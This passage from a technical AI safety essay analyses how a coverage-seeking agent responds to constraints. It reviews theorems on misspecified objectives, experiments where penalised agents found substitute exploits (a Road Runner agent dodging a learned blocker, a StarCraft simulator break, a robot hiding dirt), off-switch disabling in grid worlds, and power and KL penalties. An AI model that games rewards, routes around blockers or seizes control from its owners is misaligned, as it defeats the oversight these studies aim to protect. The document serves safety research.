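Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a more general result about objectives that omit part of what people want. In their model, the world has L attributes, and people want more of each. The attributes all draw on a limited resource, so they can't all increase forever. A designer gives a robot an objective that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot pursues it as far as possible.

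Their example is a system that recommends content. Its owners value the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four attributes can add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention. The owners include only revenue and engagement in the system's objective because these are easier to measure. The total value rises at first, then falls because the system takes attention from diversity and well-being. If no attribute can fall below zero, the system ends with about 7.1 each for revenue and engagement, a total of 14.1. An equal split among all four would give 20.

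The first theorem holds because a robot that settles with an omitted attribute above its lowest possible level isn't at its best state. It could score higher by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resource to raise one that the objective includes. So if the robot does settle, every omitted attribute must be at its minimum.

That might still be acceptable to the owners if the minimum isn't very bad. The second theorem gives the conditions under which the robot eventually brings the world's value down to any given level or below, however low that level is. For this to happen, an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The table compares these conditions with a coverage objective that has a cap on hazards, where the omitted attribute is the owners' control over their building.

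| Condition | Whether the coverage objective meets it |
|---|---|
| The objective omits something people value | Yes, if gaining power has no cost |
| People always value more of each attribute | Roughly, for exploration, safety and control |
| The objective always rewards more of what it mentions | Yes for entropy, but for safety only while the cap binds |
| Lowering any attribute makes room for more of another | Only while more power opens more states |
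| Pushing the world far in any direction makes it impossible or undesirable | Plausibly, since coverage has a ceiling and can't make up for unlimited losses elsewhere |
| The omitted attribute can fall very low | Depends on the environment |
| The robot pursues the objective to its limit | Only for an ideal optimiser |

The fourth condition matters most. Once the robot can enter all sixty rooms and divides its time evenly among them, another key adds nothing to its entropy. It can stop there even though the owners still control the safe, the alarm and the front gate. The theorem's proof fails here because taking more control from the owners no longer raises the robot's score. We can conclude only that the robot reduces the owners' control as long as doing so opens states worth the trouble.

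In a world with more states than the robot could ever visit, it may never reach that limit. It would then always gain something from further access, so the fourth condition would hold at every stage. The gains would still shrink, but the theorem requires only that they stay above zero.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider owners who can revise the objective at regular intervals. In the worst case, a robot that lowers omitted attributes for almost no gain can do so much damage between revisions that the owners' best guarantee is to switch it off at once. The result is better if the robot lowers omitted attributes only when this helps the ones the objective mentions. Each revision then leads to an improvement, provided the objective mentions the attributes people currently care about most and the robot changes the world slowly enough between revisions. A robot that presses a permanent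 switch on its first day changes the world too quickly to meet the second condition.

### Later theorems

Neth (2026) objected that the theorem covers only objectives that ignore some attributes entirely, and that an objective could instead respond to everything people value in a simplified way. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports the objection and gives a condition under which objectives that respond to every attribute can still lead to catastrophe. The objection is weaker for cost functions that list hazards, because they ignore everything that isn't on the list.

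Cross and colleagues also study a finite world in which the agent's values differ from people's in a limited share of states. If people regard no state as perfect, an error in a single state can allow the worst outcome. In their example, an agent controls two railway switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last causes a crash. The agent agrees on the first three but values the crash at 1, so as it becomes better at getting what it values, it chooses the crash every time.

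A coverage seeker that gave each setting equal time would average 0.5 on people's values. If its designers banned the crash setting, it would average 0.67. Spreading time equally also limits the damage from a bad state left out of the constraints, because the agent spends only an equal share of its time there. But this helps only when harm grows with time spent in the state. A single crash destroys the trains, and a coverage seeker with no constraint on crashes is sure to cause one, because its objective rewards it for visiting every setting.

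In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) calculate how much information a designer would have to supply to make a fixed objective safe. In their simplest case, if each outcome has a 1% chance of being safe and a one-in-a-million chance of being one the agent can bring about, a designer who requires a 90% chance of a safe result must supply at least 5.5 million bits. This assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the others, but they argue that the requirement stays very large when the agent can generalise among similar outcomes.

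Their theorem applies to objectives that assign a fixed score to each outcome. Scoring each run separately by how evenly the robot covered the building would be such an objective, and "cover everything evenly" takes very few bits to state. Yang and Spaan's state entropy doesn't fit because it depends on the average over all runs, so the value of one run depends on what the robot does in the others.

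## Experiments that penalised one behaviour and recorded what replaced it

With one partial exception, the trained agents in this section have no coverage drive. They pursue points, a reward or a set task, and researchers penalised or blocked something they did to get it. Their responses bear on premise 3, that a constraint redirects an agent without weakening it, and on premise 4, that the agent can find some route that carries no cost. But an agent that pursues points needs only one good way of getting them, while a coverage seeker gains from nearly every new state, so each result needs a separate judgement about how far it applies to the cleaning robot.

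### Hiding the dirt

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) also uses a cleaning robot as its agent. The robot moves on a grid of 25 squares, one with a disposal bin and four with dirt. In a run of 40 steps, it can move, vacuum up dirt or cover dirt with a rug. It carries one load at a time and empties it at the bin. A cheap sensor counts the squares that look clean, and the robot earns a reward of 1 whenever that count rises by one. Hiding dirt under a rug therefore earns as much as vacuuming it up, and taking the dirt to the bin earns nothing extra.

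Osei trained one robot on the sensor's count alone. She trained another with a cost function that assigned a cost of 1 to each act of hiding and to ending a run with an undelivered load, and she multiplied the cost by a fixed penalty of 2. After training, she ran each robot once.

| | Sensor alone | Sensor and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Final sensor score | 23 | 23 |
| Patches hidden | 2 | 0 |
| Loads delivered | 0 | 2 |
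| Total cost in the tally | 2 | 1 |

She writes that hiding and abandonment both disappeared, but her tally contradicts this. The penalised robot hid nothing, so its total cost of 1 must come from a load it picked up and never delivered.

The unpenalised robot's figures are also inconsistent. The sensor doesn't count the bin as clean, so the robot's score starts at 20, and a final score of 23 means that three patches were gone. The robot hid two and delivered none, so it must have been carrying the third, which would make its total cost 3, not 2. If the score is right, both robots ended with an undelivered load, and the penalty stopped only the hiding. If the cost of 2 is right, hiding fell from two acts to none while undelivered loads rose from none to one, which would be a small case of displacement even though the cost function penalised both.

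The timing of the penalty may explain why the robot left a load undelivered. When the robot hides dirt, it gets the reward of 1 and the penalty of 2 in the same step. When it abandons a load, it gets the reward at once but the penalty only at step 40, and its training discounted later rewards by 5% a step. A penalty of 2 that lies 14 or more steps ahead counts for less than 1, so for most of the run picking up dirt has a slightly positive net value even if the robot never reaches the bin. Delivering the load is worth more, but only to a robot that has learned the route. The robot's input contains no clock, so it can't tell when the run is about to end.

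Besides the charge, the two robots differed in their training data. Half of every training batch for the charged robot came from 20 recorded runs of a hand-written policy that always delivered the dirt. In an earlier version, new experience overwrote these recordings, and deliveries fell back towards the uncharged robot's level, so the recordings probably account for much of the rise in deliveries. Osei also used a single fixed layout and doesn't claim that the result would hold on others.

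No run penalised only hiding or only abandonment, which would have tested displacement. Penalising hiding alone would reveal little, because the robot can carry only one load and would have to deliver at least three to clear all four patches without hiding any. If only abandonment were penalised, the robot could still hide all four loads and get the top sensor score without delivering any.

The grid is designed so that premise 4 is false. Osei proves that the rise in the sensor score always equals deliveries plus cost, because dirt that the sensor no longer registers is either under a rug, in the bin or in the robot's hold. If a designer ended each run as soon as its cost reached a cap, the rise in the score would therefore never exceed deliveries by more than the cap. She hasn't tested that version. The proof depends on a complete list of ways to fool the sensor, which is possible in a world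 with six actions. If the robot could also hide dirt by parking on top of it, the score would rise without adding to deliveries or cost, and the equation would fail.

The robot's two tricks and honest cleaning are close substitutes because each clears a square. A coverage seeker scored on the whole grid could not substitute one for another. Each patch could be dirty, hidden or gone, so four patches would have 81 combinations. A ban on hiding would leave 16, and the robot could not make up the loss by delivering more dirt, because it would have visited those 16 anyway. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the key and the caretaker, which open the same fifty rooms, than about hazards that a coverage seeker visits for their own sake.

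### Milder wrongs in the text games

In the MACHIAVELLI games, the training penalty that removed most of the agent's excess power applied to power itself, so we can't infer from the fall in total power what penalising something else would do. The scores for separate behaviours, where random play again scores 100, show whether the agent replaced one kind of behaviour with another.

| Behaviour | Trained for points | Trained with the penalty |
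|---|---|---|
| Power: physical energy | 173.2 | 108.8 |
| Power: influence on well-being | 164.4 | 104.3 |
| Power: social influence | 167.3 | 102.0 |
| Power: money | 150.9 | 112.7 |
| Killing | 162.2 | 102.3 |
| Deception | 141.8 | 98.4 |
| Trespassing | 197.3 | 102.3 |
| Spying | 130.3 | 111.3 |

Every score fell, including those for the other harms that Mujtaba and colleagues measured. Money fell least among the forms of power, with the penalised agent keeping about a quarter of its lead over random play, compared with 3% for social influence. This could be a partial shift towards the form of power that the penalty caught least well, or it could be chance, since the unpenalised agent's money score had a standard deviation of 144 across the ten games.

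The original experiment, which Pan and colleagues published with the benchmark in 2023, had more mixed results. Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, compared its two agents across 13 kinds of wrongdoing. The penalised agent did better in ten but worse in deception, betrayal and trespassing. They suggest that it lied more because the language model that supplied the penalty left most lies unpenalised. The model had learned from everyday moral judgements, in which white lies and lies of omission are not clearly wrong, whereas the benchmark counts both as deception. They also suggest that betrayal may sometimes have been the more ethical choice available, but they lacked the data to settle this.

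In the later experiment, deception and trespassing fell steeply. The difference may be due to its choice of games, since it used only the ten of the benchmark's thirty test games that contained the widest range of harms. The experiment did not measure betrayal.

Mujtaba and colleagues also steered the points-seeking agent during play with a classifier for a single behaviour, such as killing. In agents steered this way, power tended to fall along with killing, physical harm and stealing, while deception and spying tended to rise. The researchers attribute this to how the games are written, since scenes often offer a milder wrong as the alternative to a worse one, such as lying to someone instead of killing them.

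A rule against killing may well reduce an agent's power in these games, because violent choices are also the ones that bring power. It may increase lying. The paper has no table of the agent's power under each rule alone, which would show the size of the effect on power. Its results for different strengths of steering suggest that much of the fall in power had another cause.

| Classifier's share of control | Points, steered against the behaviour | Power, steered against it | Points, steered towards it | Power, steered towards it |
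|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.7 | 163.7 | 29.7 | 163.7 |
| 20% | 19.2 | 103.1 | 19.3 | 108.8 |
| 40% | 16.7 | 98.9 | 17.1 | 111.1 |
| 60% | 14.9 | 94.8 | 15.6 | 112.8 |
| 80% | 13.0 | 89.9 | 14.4 | 112.9 |

Agents steered *towards* unwanted behaviour also had far less power than the unsteered agent. When the classifier had a 20% share of control, power dropped by about 61 points if it steered away from unwanted behaviour and 55 if it steered towards it. Most of that drop must come from sharing control, which made the agent worse at its game, judging by its score. The direction of steering accounts for about 6 points of power at a 20% share and 23 at an 80% share. This still supports the claim that the classifiers reduce what they target, but the effect is much smaller than it appears from a comparison with the unsteered agent.

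Steering during play also can't test premise 4, because the agent had finished training and couldn't learn which harmful acts the classifier missed. Only the agent trained under the penalty could have learned this.

A coverage seeker would respond to the same menus differently. Suppose a scene lets the player kill a guard, lie to him or walk away, and each choice opens an equally long story. A coverage seeker gives each story a third of its runs. If the designers ban killing, it gives the other two half each, so it lies one and a half times as often as before, even if lying gains it nothing. An agent that pursues points switches to lying only if lying earns more points than walking away. Displacement is therefore more certain for the coverage seeker, but also spread more evenly across the remaining choices. Whether its power falls along with the banned harm depends on how closely the two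 are linked, as it did when the control rooms lay behind the hazards.

### Blocked deaths in Road Runner

In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues gave agents millions of frames of play in which to find a way round a ban on one "catastrophe" in each of three Atari games. The catastrophes were moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. A person watched the first 4.5 hours of training and replaced every action that was about to cause a catastrophe with a safe one. A neural network learned to imitate these interventions and then took over for the rest of training. Whenever the network blocked an action, the agent also received a penalty.

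In Pong and Space Invaders the agents caused no catastrophes and still played well. They had little reason to look for substitutes for the banned behaviours, because nothing in Pong rewards a player for going to the bottom of the screen, and shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders normally doesn't help. Saunders and colleagues also ran a harder test in Pong, attaching the same blocker to an agent that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. The blocker stopped that agent every time too. The ban applied to the paddle's position, so it covered every way of entering the zone, just as a penalty on every step beyond a fence covers every way of getting past it.

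Losing a life in Road Runner, by contrast, could raise an agent's score. An agent that dies at the right moment replays part of the first level, where it scores more than it can on the harder second level. An early version of the blocker prevented this for about 16 million frames. Then the death rate climbed almost to the level of an agent with no oversight, because the agent had learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. The blocker had learned from images of more ordinary deaths, and Saunders and colleagues presume that the unusual position caused it to fail. They spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in its training examples and retrained it, which cut the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight.

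This is the clearest case of a nearest unblocked strategy among these experiments. The ban worked until the agent found an alternative through random exploration. The new trick was attractive for the same reason as the old one, since both let the agent replay the easy level. The agents didn't need to understand the blocker or plan around it.

Saunders and colleagues also tried penalties without blocking. In Pong and Road Runner they set the penalty higher than the most an agent could score in a whole game, so causing a catastrophe could never be worthwhile. The agents caused far fewer catastrophes than unsupervised ones, but the rate never seemed to reach zero. In Pong, this was because the agents forgot. Once an agent stopped entering the zone, it no longer received penalties there, and its tendency to enter gradually returned until it tried again. When the researchers switched off both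 learning and randomness in a trained agent, it stopped trying. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) cites this work when it recommends that designers block actions, but it argues that rewards later in a run can outweigh a penalty, which the size of the penalties in Pong and Road Runner ruled out.

A coverage drive would probably expose a blocker's weak points sooner. The top corner of the screen was rarely visited and looked unlike the rest, and a coverage drive rewards such places most. A coverage-seeking agent would have gone there even if it gained nothing by dying.

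There is also an advantage, which Saunders and colleagues point out themselves. The cost of human supervision depends on how long a person has to wait for examples. In Pong the person spent about 0.8 seconds on each observation, about one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, and the blocker needed 120 of them:

0.8 s × 166 × 120 ≈ 4.4 hours

If the agent had already learned to avoid the zone, only about one observation in 100,000 would have been a catastrophe, and the same lesson would have taken 110 days. They therefore suggest starting with agents that explore systematically and run into many catastrophes early. The cleaning robot's owners could use a coverage seeker in a simulator to discover what they need to forbid. This would help prevent acquisition only if the person watching recognised it as something to stop.

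### Patches, and penalties for what others do

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) notes that designers usually deal with unwanted behaviours one at a time, adjusting the reward until the agent stops. In one case from the strategy game StarCraft II, agents earned reward for damaging enemy units and their shields. One kind of enemy has shields that recover over time, so the agents learned to leave those enemies alive, wait for the shields to recover and attack again. The researchers closed this loophole, and the agents then found a way to break the game's simulator. *AI Finds A Way*, by Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), collected this story with 25 others, many of them from the researchers involved.

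The StarCraft patch changed the agents' rewards and didn't add a cost, but the sequence is the one Yudkowsky's argument predicts. The collection can't show how common such sequences are, because Dharna and colleagues chose the cases for being surprising and people don't send in anecdotes about patches that simply worked.

A broader penalty can produce a different kind of replacement behaviour. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied agents that lose reward for disrupting their surroundings. In small grid worlds, they showed that some versions of the penalty give an agent a reason to prevent irreversible changes, including those that other agents are about to make. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* reports similar interference from a differently designed penalty.

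The cleaning robot would have this incentive if its owners penalised it for every vase broken in the building, whoever broke it. It could avoid some penalties by locking the caretaker out of the room with the vases. A coverage seeker would have one more reason to do so, because any budget the caretaker used up would be unavailable for its own exploration. The penalty would directly reward control over a person. A cost that depends only on the robot's own position, like most of the costs in the coverage experiments, doesn't have this effect, because nobody else can increase it.

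Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) predicted in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that penalties would teach some language-model agents to misbehave in subtler ways that supervisors miss. Studies from 2025, summarised in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), found a related but different effect. Models that learned one exploit sometimes went on to others and to unrelated harmful behaviour, and some countermeasures reduced this spread.

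### A curious agent and the flowers

The partial exception mentioned at the start is an agent that played Pokémon Red for a novelty reward. Dharna and colleagues include its developer Whidden's account of it. The agent stored shrunken pictures of the screen and earned reward whenever the current screen didn't closely match any of them. This is close to a coverage drive, although it rewarded the agent for reaching each new screen once, not for spreading its time evenly.

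Whidden's agent, which was rewarded for reaching new screens, quickly left the first room and then stopped at one spot in the starting town. Moving water, swaying flowers and passing characters kept producing screens that didn't match any already stored, and watching them was easier than walking to the next town. Whidden raised the amount by which a screen had to differ to count as new. The animations then no longer earned a reward, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map.

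Here the replacement was the behaviour the designer had wanted. The agent's drive for new screens stayed as strong as before and moved to the next available source, as expected under premise 3. Whidden removed a reward rather than imposing a cost, but a large enough cost on standing near the flowers would probably have had the same effect on an agent that adds up rewards and penalties. This is a single informal account without measurements, so we can't tell from it how the agent divided its time afterwards.

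The game also has something like a master key, a move called Cut that a player teaches a Pokémon to get past a small tree blocking an important path. Learning the move harms nobody, so a designer who listed hazards would have no reason to penalise it. A researcher could train the novelty agent with and without a cost on some hazard in the area before the tree, such as losing battles, and count how many training steps each version takes to learn Cut. If the version with the cost learned it sooner, that would be direct evidence that a hazard constraint pushes an exploring agent towards access. If it learned the move later or never, the cost would probably have made the agent too cautious to get that far.

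## Constraints that charge for power or for leaving known behaviour

A cap on hazardous steps can push a coverage-seeking agent into control rooms. In the building with three hazardous, five ordinary and two control rooms, a 3% cap raised the robot's time in the control rooms from 20% to 27.7%. The designer could instead limit the robot's time in those rooms specifically, or its power in general. She could also require the robot to behave roughly as a trusted policy or group of people already does.

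### Charging for named rooms and tools

Suppose the owners add a second cap, which also limits the control rooms to 3% of steps. The robot then spends 3% of its time in the hazardous rooms, 3% in the control rooms and 94% in the ordinary ones (18.8% in each). Its entropy drops from 2.06 to 1.84. For the two control rooms, the repair works whichever door the robot uses.

But suppose one of the ordinary rooms contains a fuse box that nobody thought about. The robot spent 13.9% of its time in that room under the hazard cap and now spends 18.8%, so charging for the control rooms pushes the robot towards the fuse box, just as charging for hazards pushed it towards the control rooms. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) makes the general point with a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase. A designer can penalise that, but the robot could disrupt many other things,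 such as an electrical socket, and it may not be feasible to find and penalise them all. Charges for named forms of power work best where people have already catalogued those forms, as in the text games where Mujtaba and colleagues tested a penalty that removed most of the agent's excess power.

### Charging for empowerment

Instead of making a list, the designer can penalise a measured quantity. Amodei and colleagues consider penalising an agent's potential for influence as well as the damage it does. For example, they would prefer that a cleaning robot not carry a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics, even if it never plans to use the water there. Empowerment is a natural measure of this potential, since it rises when an agent in a locked room obtains the key.

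Empowerment gives odd results in the ten-room building. Suppose the robot still earns coverage by room, but the owners compute its empowerment from a record that also includes the lamps and lifts. At each step the robot can stay where it is, move to any other room, or flip one switch in its current room.

| Where the robot is | Outcomes it can choose between | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary room without switches | 10 | 3.32 bits |
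| Control room with one switch for all the lifts | 11 | 3.46 bits |
| Lounge with twenty lamps | 30 | 4.91 bits |

With a multiplier of 1 per bit, the robot would spend about a fifth as much time in the lounge as in an ordinary room, but 87% as much in the control room. Amodei and colleagues raise the same objection with a button that cuts the power to a million houses. It counts as only one bit of empowerment, because the agent can only press it or leave it alone. They also describe the reverse error, in which somebody writes down everything the agent does. The agent then has maximum empowerment because its actions fully determine the notes, even if the notes affect nothing.

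Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) object in *Conservative Agency* that empowerment depends too much on how the designer encodes the actions. If the owners replaced the lift switch with twenty separate buttons, the control room would score as high as the lounge.

A charge on empowerment can also reward destruction. Amodei and colleagues give the example of an agent that smashes a vase to remove its own option of smashing it later. The robot in the lounge could break the lamps to lower its charge permanently without reducing its coverage, because the coverage drive counts only rooms. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) repeat the warning about perverse incentives and mention charging only for the irreversible or destructive part of empowerment. That would protect the lamps but do little to discourage the robot from taking the master key, because it can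 always put the key back.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli measure power by what the agent could achieve. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals that it never actually pursues. For each goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most future reward the agent could collect for that goal after taking action a in state s. The penalty adds up how much an action changes these amounts, compared with doing nothing:

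penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

The agent then trains on its ordinary reward minus a share of this penalty:

R(s, a) − w × penalty(s, a) / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, nothing)

Here w is a fixed weight. Dividing by the total puts the penalty on the same scale in every environment.

The absolute value means that the agent is penalized for gaining ability as well as for losing it. The penalty on gains matters because the owners need to be able to correct the agent. If an agent disables its off switch when it is about to be switched off, it can do more for every goal than it otherwise could, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this.

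The researchers tested the method in five small grid worlds. In the first three, an agent had to reach a goal without permanently pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a pacing person, or disabling its off-switch. In the fourth, it earned its reward by saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt, and failed if it then put the vase back on the belt. The fifth tested whether it would block a pallet on its way to a person.

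| Version of the penalty | Tests failed |
|---|---|
| No penalty | crate, person, off-switch |
| Gains and losses, compared with doing nothing for several steps | none |
| Losses only | off-switch |
| Gains and losses, looking one step ahead | off-switch |
| Compared with the starting state | off-switch, pallet |
| Compared with a world where the agent never acted | vase |

The auxiliary goals were random, so they contained no information about crates, people or vases. The researchers used thirty by default, but five were enough. They take this as evidence that the ability to achieve one goal is correlated with the ability to achieve others.

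The one-step version fails the off-switch test for a reason that matters for the key. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, and the discount factor is 0.996, the value in most of their tests. Disabling the switch now is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because Q is calculated as if the agent acts optimally from then on, which here means disabling the switch on the next step. The penalty is therefore 1, although doing nothing actually leads to shutdown, which is worth 0. Turner and colleagues fix this by letting both futures run for several steps before comparing them. By then the agent that did nothing is already off, so the penalty reflects the full difference.

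The fix does not work for the master key. Suppose the key hangs within the robot's reach, ten rooms are open, the key opens fifty more, and each auxiliary goal gives every room a random value between 0 and 1. After nine steps of doing nothing, the key is still there, so Q still includes everything the robot could do with it. Taking the key saves the robot only one step, and the penalty is about 0.2% of the total. The fix also fails in the ten-room building. The robot can walk into a control room at any time, so entering one hardly changes what it could achieve, and it would go on spending about 27.7% of its time there.

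If the caretaker is about to lock the key away for good, the comparison does show a difference. The best of sixty rooms is worth 60/61 on average and the best of ten is worth 10/11, so the penalty for taking the key is about 8.2% of the total. Even then, the penalty shrinks as the robot's territory grows. For a robot that already has sixty rooms, the penalty for gaining another fifty is only about 0.75% of the total, roughly an eleventh as much, while the gain in entropy falls only from 1.79 to 0.61. A weight just large enough to stop the first expansion would have to be nearly four times as large to stop the second.

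A designer could compute Q assuming the robot never touches the key, but she would then have to name the key. In his later thesis, Turner reports that the method also works in more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life, without lowering performance on the intended task. He presents the method as a way to reduce an agent's impact, and writes that the thesis offers no approach that reliably prevents agents from seeking power.

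### Charging for the harm an agent could do

Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, define the power of agent j over agent i as the amount by which j could reduce i's expected reward by acting as harmfully as possible for a single step. Each agent then maximises its task reward minus a weight times the power the others hold over it.

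The test was a cooking game in which two agents make soup. A shared pot in the middle is quicker to use than the agents' private pots, but a partner can ruin a soup there by adding the wrong ingredient. With a weight of 0.25, agents penalized for power gave up about 10% of their task reward, while the power over each of them fell by about 60%. In a second version, mixing ingredients caused an explosion and a loss of 100,000 points. With a weight of 0.0001, the power over the two agents fell from about 140,000 and 242,000 to under 140 each, and they again gave up about 10% of their reward.

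A method that needs less computation failed in the explosion game. During training, it replaced a partner's action with a hostile one with a probability equal to the weight. At a probability of one in ten thousand per step, the agents saw too few hostile actions to learn from, and the power over them stayed at about 297,000 and 78,000. The method that worked calculated the worst possible action at every step, which requires a simulator that the researchers can rewind to try alternatives.

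Li and Dennis limit the power that teammates hold over an agent, whereas the robot's owners want to limit its power over them. The definition can be turned round. Suppose the most damage the robot could do in one step is worth 40 to the owners when it is in a control room and 1 when it is anywhere else. If they cap the average at 5, the share of time c that it spends in control rooms must satisfy:

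40c + 1 × (1 − c) ≤ 5

So c is at most 10.3%. This measure also handles the button for a million houses correctly, because it counts the loss instead of the number of choices.

The measure misses harm that takes more than one step. If the robot holds the key to a locked safe, a single hostile step only opens the safe, and the robot's normal behaviour afterwards leaves the contents alone, so the measured power is zero until the safe is open. Li and Dennis leave longer deviations to future work. The calculation also requires a number for what every outcome is worth to the owners, which the owners could not write down when they listed the hazards.

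### The drive against the charge

Li and Dennis's agents pursued a task reward, and Turner and colleagues' agents pursued a single goal, so a moderate penalty could outweigh the agents' possible gain. In the grid worlds, reaching the goal was worth 1. A penalty weight above 1 always stopped the agent from finishing, because finishing ended its ability to pursue the auxiliary goals. In general, no fixed weight has this effect on a coverage seeker, because its reward for a state grows without limit as the state becomes rarer.

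With a budget instead of a fixed weight, the settled multiplier, or price of the constraint, shows how hard the drive pulls the other way. In the ten-room building, with the 3% cap on hazards in place:

| Time allowed in control rooms | Price of the constraint |
|---|---|
| 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.3% | 4.9 |
| 0.03% | 7.2 |

A tight budget keeps the robot out of states the measure scores as powerful, but it also increases what the robot would gain from a powerful state that the measure scores too low. Under the 0.3% budget, an uncharged step in a control room would be worth 6.5 to the robot, compared with 1.6 for a step in an ordinary room.

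### Staying close to a reference policy

The designer can avoid measuring power altogether. Among the constraints that Wolf and colleagues allow is a limit on how far the agent's occupancy may move from that of a reference policy, which they propose for learning from an expert. They measure the distance by the *KL divergence*:

D(d ‖ d_ref) = Σ d(s, a) log [d(s, a) / d_ref(s, a)]

The sum runs over all pairs of states and actions. It is zero when the two occupancies are identical, and it grows when the agent often does things that the reference policy rarely does.

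Suppose the reference policy spends 3% of its time in the control rooms and the designer allows a divergence of 0.05 nats. Let q be the agent's share of time there. If we lump all the control-room pairs together and everything else together, the divergence between the two lumps can't be larger than the full divergence. So any policy that respects the limit must satisfy:

q ln(q/0.03) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/0.97) ≤ 0.05

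At q = 0.098 the first term is about 0.116 and the second about −0.066, so their sum reaches the limit. Under any policy within the limit, the robot can therefore spend at most about 9.8% of its time in the control rooms. This holds whether it gets in with a key, through the caretaker or on a delivery trolley, because the calculation depends only on where it spends its time.

A coverage seeker would go up to the bound. Suppose the reference policy spends 1% of its time in each hazardous room, 1.5% in each control room and 18.8% in each ordinary room, and the 3% cap on hazards also applies. The robot then maximises its entropy by spending 9.8% of its time in the control rooms combined. Its entropy is about 1.96, not far below the 2.06 it reached with the hazard cap alone. A bound above about 0.4 nats would no longer restrict it.

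Wolf and colleagues tested the constraint on a simulated point that moves around a flat area. Their reference policy always headed for the centre. As they raised the allowance, the agent headed for the centre less and covered the area more evenly. They measured coverage but not power, and the area contained nothing to acquire.

How well the limit works depends on the reference policy. The table gives the most time any policy can spend in the control rooms with an allowance of 0.05 nats.

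| Reference policy's share | Largest share allowed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 2.3% |
| 1% | 5.5% |
| 3% | 9.8% |
| 10% | 20.7% |

If the reference policy carries the master key all day, perhaps because the designer recorded it from a caretaker, the robot is allowed to do so too. Even with a good reference policy, a 9.8% share leaves the robot enough time to press a switch that permanently unlocks the doors. If the reference policy presses that switch on one step in a million, the robot may still press it on about 0.6% of its steps, or six times in a 1,000-step day.

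The constraint rules out pressing the switch only if the reference policy never presses it, because the divergence is then infinite for any policy that does. But the divergence is also infinite for any policy that enters a harmless room the reference policy never enters, so the robot can't explore anything new. It can only divide its time more evenly among things the reference policy already does.

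Experiments on reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on a flawed reward without doing what its designers wanted, have given mixed results. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) reports that limiting the divergence of an agent's occupancy from that of a base policy can prevent reward hacking while the true reward still rises. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports less favourable results. In each of four grid worlds, researchers trained a safe policy, a policy that exploited the flawed reward, and an ideal policy that had access to the true reward. They then looked for a weight on the KL divergence from the safe policy that would rank the ideal policy first. In two of the worlds, no such weight existed in any of ten runs, and in the other two the result depended on how the agents chose their actions. This suggests that, in many cases, a penalty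 strong enough to suppress the exploits would also suppress useful improvements. However, the researchers only ranked finished policies, so an agent trained under the penalty might have found a better compromise.

In practice, a designer often has a learned model of a trusted person's behaviour instead of the person's exact policy. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that a KL limit to such a model stops being reliable when the agent is advanced. Their proof uses algorithmic information theory and covers models that predict the trusted policy by Bayesian reasoning. They also trained a language model with reinforcement learning and found evidence that the result is plausibly relevant, but say that current systems are too weak to show the exact failure. For example, a model may give a small probability to pressing the switch even if the person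 would never press it.

### Learning the constraint from what people avoid

A reference policy limits the robot to roughly what one policy does. *Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* tries to infer the rules behind people's behaviour, so that a robot can follow them and otherwise act freely. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual approach. The learner knows the demonstrators' reward and assumes that they pursue it well. A run that breaks a rule has probability zero, and any other run has a probability proportional to exp(β × its reward), where β measures how closely the demonstrators stick to the best runs. To find the rules that make the recorded runs most probable, the learner trains a policy under its current guess, compares it with the demonstrations, and tightens the guess where the policy goes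 and the demonstrators don't.

Suppose observers record the ten-room building for twenty days, and each day a cleaner picks one room to work in, always an ordinary one. The learner already forbids the hazardous rooms. If the control rooms were allowed and equally rewarding, the chance of never seeing a cleaner choose one would be (5/7)²⁰, or about 0.12%. The record is therefore about 840 times as probable if the control rooms are forbidden, so the learner forbids them too, although nobody listed them.

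If the cleaners have little to gain in the control rooms, so that each is a hundredth as likely to be chosen as an ordinary room, the record is only 1.08 times as probable under a ban as without one, and the learner has almost no reason to infer a ban. If the control rooms were locked and the learner knows this, the record is no evidence at all. The method catches unlisted hazards, such as a wet floor on the shortest route, because people had a reason to cross and went round. It has less evidence about power, because the people it learns from may have no use for it. A cleaner leaves the master key on its hook because she doesn't need it, but a coverage-seeking agent does need it.

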